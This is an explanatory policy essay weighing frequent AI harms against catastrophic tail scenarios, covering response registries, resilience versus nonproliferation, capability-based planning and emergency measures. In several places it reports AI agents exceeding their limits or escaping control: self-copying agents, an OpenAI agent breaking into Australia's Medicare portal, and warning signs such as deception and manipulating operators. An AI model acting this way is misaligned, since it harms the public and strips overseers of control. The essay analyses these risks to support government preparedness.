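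Frequent harms also fall heavily on people with little to spare, such as benefit claimants and clerical workers. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off can reasonably spend more on reducing these harms than expected loss alone would justify.

### Does routine work prepare institutions for emergencies?

One argument for addressing likely harms first is that fixing ordinary services also gives a government some preparation for disasters. A benefits agency that corrects its mistakes every week has trained caseworkers, accurate records and staffed phone lines, all of which it would need in a larger crisis. An agency that can't pay people on time in a normal year is unlikely to manage it during a disaster.

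However, some emergencies need powers and skills that agencies never develop through ordinary work. If an AI agent copied itself onto servers in three countries, for example, somebody would need the legal authority to order data centres to disconnect those servers. Fraud investigators spend months gathering evidence and give the suspect a chance to respond, which works well for fraud but would be far too slow for the agent. Exercises and past crises can test how much of an agency's everyday skill carries over to emergencies.

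Mengesha gives three examples of special arrangements that other fields have built for such moments. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an incident. The United States gives each critical industry a lead agency that brings its companies together. Hospitals and power stations would not have developed these arrangements through their daily work alone.

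AI emergencies may not fit such categories neatly. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Developers have internal rules for when to delay a release, but these rules don't cover what should happen in such cases or what other companies and governments would do.

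### Mengesha's case for spending more on response

Mengesha's view that prevention matters most against existential disasters is compatible with the view that the next pound should go to response, as a simple formula shows:

expected loss = chance that prevention fails × damage × (1 − share of damage that the response avoids)

Suppose prevention has a 1% chance of failing, failure would cause £1,000 billion of damage, and there is no response capacity. The expected loss is £10 billion. Reducing the chance of failure to 0.9% would lower the expected loss by £1 billion, and so would a response that avoids a tenth of the damage. The better investment is whichever costs less. If governments and companies have already paid for the easy improvements in prevention but almost none in response, improving response will probably cost less. Mengesha doesn't estimate either cost, so the argument is plausible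 but unquantified.

Under the formula, a response avoids no harm if everyone dies, so only prevention helps. Response capacity is most valuable for disasters that kill many people or disable a country but leave someone able to respond.

Mengesha thinks the main shortage is coordination. In experiments where players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, groups often raise enough when they know exactly how much they need, but contributions collapse when the threshold is uncertain. This happens even among players who want the group to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. AI developers and governments are in a similar position, since they disagree about how much risk is too much and can't see one another's plans.

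The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what they would do, what would trigger it, and which resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and some companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

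Such a registry would be cheap to start, because it needs only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. But it could do harm if officials mistook filed plans for readiness. Mengesha admits that organisations might file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. A government could guard against this by choosing a plan at random and asking the organisation to carry it out the same day.

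### When slow damage ends in catastrophe

The arguments so far treat likely harms and tail scenarios as competing priorities, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that likely harms can build up into a tail scenario. Most writing on existential risk describes a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people). Kasirzadeh adds an *accumulative* kind, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

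She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept basic income payments too low to make up for it. Surveillance and fabricated media have destroyed much of the public's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer believe officials trying to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

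A simple model with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. A society starts with 100 points of resilience. AI harms remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 4, so after 20 years it has 60 points left. A huge blackout then removes 60 points, and the society collapses. If the government had spent enough to restore 6 points a year, the society would still have had 100 points before the blackout and would have survived. Spending on likely harms would then have prevented a catastrophe.

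In this model, people repair the damage at the same rate however bad things get. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to a similar assumption in the accounts of gradual catastrophe. They include feedback that makes each problem worse, he argues, but leave out the people who would organise, vote and protest against what was happening. Suppose instead that each year's repairs restore a fifth of whatever is missing. The losses then stop growing when repairs match new damage:

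0.2 × 30 points = 6 points a year

The society settles at about 70 points and survives the blackout whenever it comes. Kasirzadeh assumes the opposite, that a society gets worse at correcting itself as damage builds up. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal gives some support to both assumptions. The reaction was strong enough to bring down a cabinet, but five years later the government still hadn't finished compensating the victims.

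Resistance may itself be dangerous. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can make even a sound one fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over may set off a serious social conflict before any AI system could take over.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path that may not need a trigger. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army, where they can refuse orders. If AI systems do this work instead, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want. The paper points to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive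 to its citizens, even if it still held elections.

Direct cash payments are among the most reliable ways to deal with very fast job losses, but they could make the slow loss of control worse. If AI puts most people out of work and the state supports them, the state gains economic power over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because it solves an economic problem by relying more heavily on the state.

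The state's leverage over people who depend on its payments is a reason to design those payments carefully, not to withhold them, since destitute citizens have even less influence. A legal entitlement that no minister can withdraw gives the state less leverage than a discretionary grant, and citizens who own shares in AI companies would have some income that doesn't depend on the state. Pensioners are an encouraging example. Many live largely on state payments, and politicians in most democracies try hard to please them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that votes count for less once AI systems draft the laws and advise the ministers.

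*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford basic necessities. On this account, managing the risk depends mostly on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Labour and welfare ministries would do much of this work, although few people think of them as guarding against existential risk.

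A researcher at OpenAI and Harvard guesses in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that if AI turns out very badly, the most likely cause will be a combination of smaller failures. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts all new models to its own use and the developers' research. China starts a secret programme in response, and one side eventually strikes first. Because a hasty safety measure contributes to the disaster in this example, governments should also prepare for the risk of overreacting to a moderate incident.

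All this weakens the division between likely harms and tail scenarios but doesn't remove it. An engineered virus would kill people in well-run countries too, and honest benefit decisions would not stop it. Kasirzadeh herself recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to protect against sudden catastrophe. She also recommends a network of bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find, to protect against catastrophe that develops slowly.

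### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Central control usually means *nonproliferation*, or trying to prevent harm by limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities. A government might require developers to have licences, restrict exports of computer chips, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject most such measures and build resilience instead.

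They take this position because they see AI as a technology like electricity, which took decades to change the economy and which people controlled by ordinary means. If that is right, inequality, job losses and surveillance matter far more than a machine takeover. They liken this shift in attention to Kasirzadeh's, but they don't expect the slow harms to become existential. They blame those harms mainly on how people and companies use AI for their own ends.

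They first object that governments can't enforce nonproliferation for long, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that nonproliferation would make society fragile. If thousands of services relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. And if somebody stole a restricted model, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

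In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, where rivals can match the best models within months. Nonproliferation therefore relies on a single chokepoint, and a cheaper way to train models could defeat it. Resilience spreads the defences across many organisations, so no single failure removes them all.

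Keeping a new AI ability from attackers for a few months can help a well-prepared country a lot, but it achieves little without preparation. Suppose hospitals begin to secure their systems as soon as a new hacking ability appears in a restricted model, and need 18 months to finish. If the restriction keeps the ability from attackers for 4 months, the hospitals are in danger for 14 months instead of 18. If extra engineers could finish the work in 6 months, the same restriction would leave the hospitals in danger for only 2. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this argument. They think testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard chip export controls as a modest measure.

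Some of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as releasing models openly, would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible with open models, because nobody can recall a model once many people have downloaded it.

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) raises the same worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He calls the 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, and then asks, "But what if it's wrong?" He notes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI might make a comparable leap if models begin to build better models. Developers can't always predict which abilities a new model will have, so Thompson thinks the danger may justify "extraordinary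 regulations", including limits on what companies can sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such powers have serious drawbacks and are hard to contain. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who have done nothing wrong, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, software has also been better than people at finding certain security flaws, and because anyone could use it, defenders used it to fix their own systems.

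These examples are reassuring about tools, but some AI agents now choose their own targets, which the older tools did not do. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers had a clear advantage for a while in the internet's early years, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be "at real risk" this time.

The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would work against a very capable opponent. A good password stops a common thief but not a national intelligence agency, which will find another way in. It is better to avoid having such an opponent, which for AI means building systems without harmful aims. Using AI to defend against AI would also fail if the defending system had the same hidden aims as the attacker.

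The forecasters also don't accept that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to surprises. They ask whether, after a terrorist attack, it would be easier to cut off the terrorists' money in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison works well for stopping an attacker, but less well for keeping services running, where having several suppliers helps.

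Even so, the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency rules for developers, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagree mainly about measures that reduce one danger but increase another.

### Which premises still hold in December 2026?

Of the two essays' claims that events have since tested, the prediction that AI would change employment slowly has held up best, because the clearest losses so far are among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. In May, Thompson described economic growth as average. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) links the latest upward revision to investment in AI and to consumer spending. Output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according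 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so building AI seems to be adding more to growth so far than using it.

People can adopt AI quickly even when the economy changes slowly. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. A health ministry that counts only official AI projects would miss nearly all of this use.

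The claim that restrictions provide only months of delay also looks roughly right. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading ones. But Anthropic used the short restriction to help defenders, so the case supports limited delay as well as scepticism about permanent control.

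Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even if it is much too high, the increase was hardly gradual.

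They also thought there were few real-world tasks in which AI would far surpass people, as it does in chess. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which its agents had found in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). A defender of the essay could say that mathematics resembles chess because a computer can check the result, while a benefits office has no similar way to check that it has treated someone fairly. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that public services will change slowly, but a weaker one on safety, because computers can check much of AI research too.

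Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and of their premises this one has aged worst. They expected that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did something fairly similar, and OpenAI took weeks to notice. Australia responded by planning new rules, which is how societies usually treat a normal technology. Even so, a government can't assume that developers will catch bad behaviour before release or soon after.

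Such incidents don't show that AI systems are pursuing secret goals. The OpenAI and Harvard researcher describes most current failures as *bounded misalignment*, in which a system pursues the task it was given in a way the user would never have wanted. If that is right, one AI system can still help monitor another, because the two are unlikely to conspire. The most important question is whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve. If each generation had 10% less of it than the one before, about 35% would remain after ten generations, but if each had 10% more, the problem would be about 2.6 times as large. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one well enough to know whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

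In May, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing. Since then, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitment is voluntary, so the complaint is only partly out of date.

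### Disagreements about facts and about values

More evidence could narrow some of these disputes but not others.

| Question | Fact or value? | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do societies repair damage faster or slower as AI harms build up? | Fact | Recovery times after repeated failures |
| Does misalignment grow or shrink as models improve? | Fact | Tests and incident rates for successive models |
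| How much time do restrictions buy? | Fact | The gap between restricted and freely available models |
| Does routine work build emergency skills? | Fact | Exercises and reviews of past crises |
| Do known victims have a stronger claim than unknown ones? | Value | Moral and political argument |
| How much freedom should people give up to reduce an uncertain danger? | Value | Moral and political argument |

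People often argue about values as if they were arguing about facts. Two officials might agree that a type of model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about banning it, because one thinks the state must prove its case before restricting anyone and the other thinks developers must prove that their products are safe. A better estimate of the probability wouldn't settle their disagreement unless it was far from 1%. People also mistake disagreements about facts for disagreements about values. An official who dismisses extreme risks may sound indifferent to human life but may think the probability is close to zero.

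Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions that rest on disputed beliefs. The AI Futures Project asks whether they apply this principle consistently, since rules against biased AI systems also restrict companies, and reasonable people disagree about those rules too. One possible answer is that courts and auditors can already identify people whom biased systems have harmed. But this answer would require evidence of past harm before restricting anyone, which works well for frequent harms but would rule out restrictions to prevent any disaster that had not yet happened.

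## Which preparations help with both likely harms and tail scenarios?

Officials who disagree about which harms to address first can still agree to fund a measure that helps with several of them. For example, caseworkers who can decide claims without software are useful both when an update goes wrong and when a government has to shut down the data centre that runs the software. A measure that is worth having whatever happens is called a *no-regret measure*. Many measures sound this widely useful, so planners need a way to check which ones are.

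### Planning around capabilities instead of forecasts

*Capability-based planning*, which began in defence, starts from what a government must be able to do rather than what is likely to happen. Planners write varied scenarios, list the capabilities the government would need in each, and favour those that many scenarios share. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented servers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to make the cloud company disconnect the servers, without estimating how likely the scenario is.

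The choice of scenarios can still introduce a forecast without planners noticing. The US Department of Homeland Security based its 2007 list of target capabilities on 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out.

*Robust decision making*, a related method from RAND, compares whole plans. Analysts run each plan through many futures, look for those in which it fails badly, improve it and try again. One common measure is *regret*, meaning how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for that future. Suppose a benefits agency can either buy faster claims software or train reserve caseworkers. With invented figures, the total cost of each choice, including any damage, is:

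| Plan | Calm year | Surge in claims | Software failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software | £20m | £60m | £200m | £120m |
| Reserve caseworkers | £30m | £70m | £80m | £10m |

The software is cheaper in two of the three futures, but a planner who wants to avoid large regrets would choose the caseworkers. The software saves £10 million when it works and costs an extra £120 million when it fails, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of failure is below 10 ÷ 130, or about 8%. An official who puts that chance at 15% and one who puts it at 40% would therefore both choose the caseworkers.

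### The August 2026 pilot

Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues applied these methods to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They started with four classes of emergency: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain or keep power.

For each class, the researchers chose three features with two possible values and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes, and the library has 28 scenarios. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers took the most severe.

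They also listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- Is the capability applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time without specific preparation?
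- Is it necessary, meaning that nothing else could realistically replace it?

If the capability isn't applicable, the rater leaves the rest blank. Otherwise the rater scores its effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis) and its side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe, such as harm that lasts for years). Separate scores show when a measure is both powerful and dangerous.

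The rater must also decide when the government would act. This is the earliest time when the need exists, officials acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. The rule keeps raters from assuming that officials would know things that only become clear later.

Once the ratings exist, a government can choose among five decision rules:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it... |
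|---|---|
| No-regret | is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | is at least partly effective and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

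Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Every scenario has equal weight, however probable it seems.

Coordination did well under most rules, and the two leading capabilities were mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use counted in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help somewhat in most emergencies, while containment decides the outcome in fewer. If a fuller study confirmed that coordination does well under most rules, a government could begin work on it before agreeing how much risk to accept.

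Existential scenarios required only a few capabilities that other scenarios did not, all of them powers to contain computing hardware, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. Governments could therefore prepare for these worst cases with fairly specific measures.

Buying part of that insurance might achieve little, however. The researchers judged that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all would work is

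0.9¹² ≈ 28%

Biological scenarios depended on far fewer capabilities. Governments could also improvise more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks, because they already have institutions for both. Even so, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation in advance.

These results show how the method works but are weak evidence about which capabilities to fund. The researchers did the rating themselves, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Only seven scenarios were existential. Because scenarios are weighted equally, adding ten more cyberattacks to the library would raise the scores of cyber capabilities. "Mobilising institutions" is a much broader description than "containing computing hardware", so the wording may partly explain its high rank. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative, and the method produces a rough order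 of priorities but doesn't estimate how much to spend on each.

The pilot's scenarios are also all severe, so it can't show whether a capability that helps with an AI-assisted pandemic would help people wrongly refused benefits.

### Six measures against five harms

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that debate about AI focuses too much on extreme outcomes. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Frequent "normal" AI accidents, each well short of a catastrophe, might together cancel out much of the benefit of AI. Comparisons of preparedness measures should therefore cover ordinary failures as well as disasters.

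The table below scores each measure against likely harms and tail scenarios on a simplified scale. A 2 means the response would go much worse without the measure, a 1 means the measure helps somewhat, and a 0 means it makes little difference. These scores are judgements, and another planner could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Measure | Job losses | Benefits-system failure | Major cyberattack | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control |
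|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Surge staffing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manual fallback | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefit triggers | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Health surveillance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Emergency powers over computing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

**Incident reporting** requires companies and agencies to tell a central body quickly when an AI system does harm. When a benefits system fails, that body could notice a pattern where each local office sees only unrelated complaints. After a cyberattack, one victim's report lets others fix the same flaw. When an AI agent escapes control, its developer may be the only one who knows. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would therefore give developers 24 hours to notify the government, which could coordinate containment. A report that someone had asked an AI system for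 help with a virus might identify a culprit, but hospitals would probably see the disease first. Reporting does little about job losses, because there is no incident to report when an employer doesn't hire.

**Surge staff** are people a government can reassign or call up at short notice. They can process a sudden rise in claims, reopen claims that were wrongly refused, and trace the contacts of infected people. During a cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system, they can keep services running on paper, but extra clerks can't remove an intruder from a network.

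**Manual fallback** is the ability to run a service without its usual software. It is essential when the software fails or an attacker locks it. It also matters if people lose control of an AI system, because officials will hesitate to switch the system off if hospitals can't work without it. It adds little when people lose their jobs, because the agency serving them still has working software, which is faster than manual work. It is also a poor fit for a pandemic, because the computers still work and paper systems need more staff when staff are ill.

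**Benefit triggers**, which automatically raise payments when unemployment climbs, help people who lose their jobs and, in a pandemic, people who can't work because of the disease or the restrictions. They would also help somewhat if a cyberattack or an escaped AI agent closed workplaces for weeks, but only if the benefits system could still make payments.

**Health surveillance**, the testing and reporting that reveal unusual outbreaks, could give a government extra days or weeks to respond to an engineered virus. It has almost no use against the other four harms unless one of them also leads to an outbreak.

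**Emergency powers over computing** are the legal authority and technical means to make data centres and cloud companies disconnect an AI system. If people lost control of a system, these powers may be the only way to stop it. In a cyberattack, they could cut off servers that the attackers had rented, but attackers also hijack other people's computers, often abroad. Faulty benefits software doesn't require emergency powers, because the agency running it can already switch it off. Disconnecting a model wouldn't restore jobs that employers had already cut, or stop a virus that was already spreading.

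Surge staffing is the only measure that helps with all five harms. Incident reporting and benefit triggers each help with four, manual fallback with three and emergency powers with two. But for the pandemic and loss of control alone, all six measures rank equally, because each is essential to exactly one of the two. A government that adopted only the most widely useful measures could have plenty of staff but lack the authority to stop an escaped AI agent.

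The table also undercounts uses unrelated to AI. Health surveillance has the narrowest row, but it detects influenza and food poisoning every year, which alone may well justify its cost. Emergency powers have few everyday uses and could do serious damage. For example, disconnecting the wrong data centre might also cut off a hospital's records, so these powers would fail the do-no-harm rule however effective they were.

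Most countries seem to lack some of the measures that would help with both likely harms and tail scenarios. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed unpublished arrangements. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth had them for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, also warns that "reporting is not response". The United States has state reporting laws but no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

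### Does everyday capacity carry over to emergencies?

The high ratings for surge staffing and manual fallback depend on the assumption that capacity built for routine disruptions also works in extreme ones. The best evidence on this comes from health emergencies and is mixed.

In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, Nigeria, one of the largest cities in Africa. Health officials responded using staff and an emergency centre model from their polio eradication programme. They traced nearly 900 contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. The polio teams had spent years finding people, visiting homes and recording who needed another visit, and tracing Ebola contacts involves mostly the same work.

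After MERS, a disease similar to Covid-19, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government made it possible to approve new diagnostic tests quickly during an outbreak. It approved its first commercial Covid-19 test in early February 2020. Britain's influenza plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading the new virus. Capacity built for one emergency seems to help most in another when people have to do nearly the same work, even if the cause is different.

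Equipment prepared for one kind of emergency is of little use in another without trained people to operate it. In April 2020 the British government opened a temporary hospital in a London exhibition centre, with space for up to 4,000 beds. It treated only 54 patients in the first wave of Covid-19, partly because it had too few specialist nurses. Existing hospitals expanded their own intensive care instead, often by assigning more patients to each nurse.

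Manual fallback has a better record, but it is slow. When criminals locked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals stayed open but cancelled many appointments, and restoring nearly all the systems took about four months. A 2 for manual fallback therefore means only that a service continues in some form.

The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between pandemic-preparedness indexes and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. This is a correlation, and trust may partly reflect other advantages of those countries. Still, it gives governments a reason to treat the honest correction of ordinary mistakes as preparation for disasters, because people who remember being charged a false debt may ignore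 the same government's advice in an epidemic.

Some emergency management work is similar whatever the cause. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, describes a five-year RAND project that drew on discussions with more than 50 incident managers and other experts. The project identified five general areas of incident management, including sharing information, planning the response and managing resources. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China has used this overlap by adding AI security incidents to its general emergency plan.

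The ability to recognise that an emergency has begun may transfer less well from one kind of emergency to another. A flood is obvious, but a cyberattack may look like a series of unrelated faults. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends that governments and companies agree beforehand how to decide when a significant incident has occurred.

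Governments have often waited too long to make such agreements. According to research by Chatham House, a London policy institute, officials did not build the networks they needed for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19 until those crises were under way. Chatham House suggests extending existing arrangements. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, could use its crisis procedures for a financial shock caused by AI.

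### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Before a government can strengthen these capacities, it needs to know where they are weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a set of indicators for this, in three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Hospital beds per person, reliance on online banking |
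| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Medical stockpiles, emergency training, cyber specialists |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce future harm | Screening of DNA orders, security standards, training of new specialists |

Some indicators apply to many kinds of harm. For example, tax revenue as a share of the economy gives some indication of how well a state could pay for both unemployment benefits and hospitals.

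Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, using public data. The country ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, but had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in wealthy countries. In 2024, only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices. In a small survey in Queensland, two of six hospitals had held training for chemical or biological emergencies in the previous year. Australia had no rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus.

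Each of these findings identifies something an institution could fix. But without a target level of resilience or figures for comparable countries, Gandhi and colleagues couldn't say whether Australia was prepared enough. Some of the data were also several years old, and many of the health figures came from an international preparedness index. Indexes of that kind didn't predict Covid-19 infections, so the framework is more useful for finding specific gaps than for forecasting how well a country would do.

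The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but thought the definitions were too undeveloped to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, using Microsoft's public documents as a test case. A supplier makes society more vulnerable as more essential services depend on its agents. It adds coping capacity if it gives customers tools to detect failures quickly and helps them recover. A benefits agency could make these points conditions of a contract, but it would need to test the tools itself because public documents describe what a company offers and don't show how well its tools work.

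### Planning for loss of control

RAND ran exercises to examine how a government might respond to a loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading around the world.

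The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was an escaped AI system. They couldn't do both, so they wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly. They also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

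Much of the players' list consisted of jobs for particular institutions:

- Agencies and manufacturers would need a way to shut down specific machines without shutting down everything.
- Government AI specialists, possibly working with developers, would have to analyse an unfamiliar model within hours or days.
- Banks, food suppliers and hospitals would need backup systems.
- Officials would need secure communications that didn't rely on compromised networks.
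- Diplomats would need a channel to China, which they would have to set up beforehand.

The backups and secure communications the players wanted would be just as useful in an ordinary cyberattack, but the weapons they wanted against a rogue AI agent probably wouldn't be.

The exercises show what informed people would want in a crisis, but not that it would work. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. By the second half of the scenario, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. An emergency plan can help with the first kind. For the second, a government would need to have limited what an AI system could reach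 before the incident began.

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. The report recommends that governments agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and consider mandatory reporting. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and the manipulation of human operators.

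Warning signs are useful only if somebody has already decided what to do when they appear. A simple plan might require a developer to call a named agency within an hour if one of its agents copies itself outside the developer's systems. If the developer can't confirm within six hours that it has removed every copy, a minister could order cloud companies to suspend the accounts involved. These time limits are invented, and a real plan would need ones that engineers had tested. Even this short plan specifies who calls whom and who can give the order, and it would also have helped with a smaller incident such as the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

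### Measures that nobody has tested against AI

Emergency powers over computing have the weakest record of the six measures. No government has had to use them against an AI agent spreading between countries, so nobody knows whether cloud companies would act in time or how many innocent customers they would cut off. AI incident reporting is in use but too new for anyone to know whether it reduces harm. Benefit triggers have worked in recessions, but recessions usually end, and AI could eliminate some jobs permanently. Health surveillance has detected many natural outbreaks, but an attacker might choose a virus that spreads widely before anyone feels ill.

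Organisations have the most experience with surge staffing and manual fallback. Most of that experience comes from places where staff already knew how to do the work by hand, but staff at an agency that has relied on AI for ten years may not know how.

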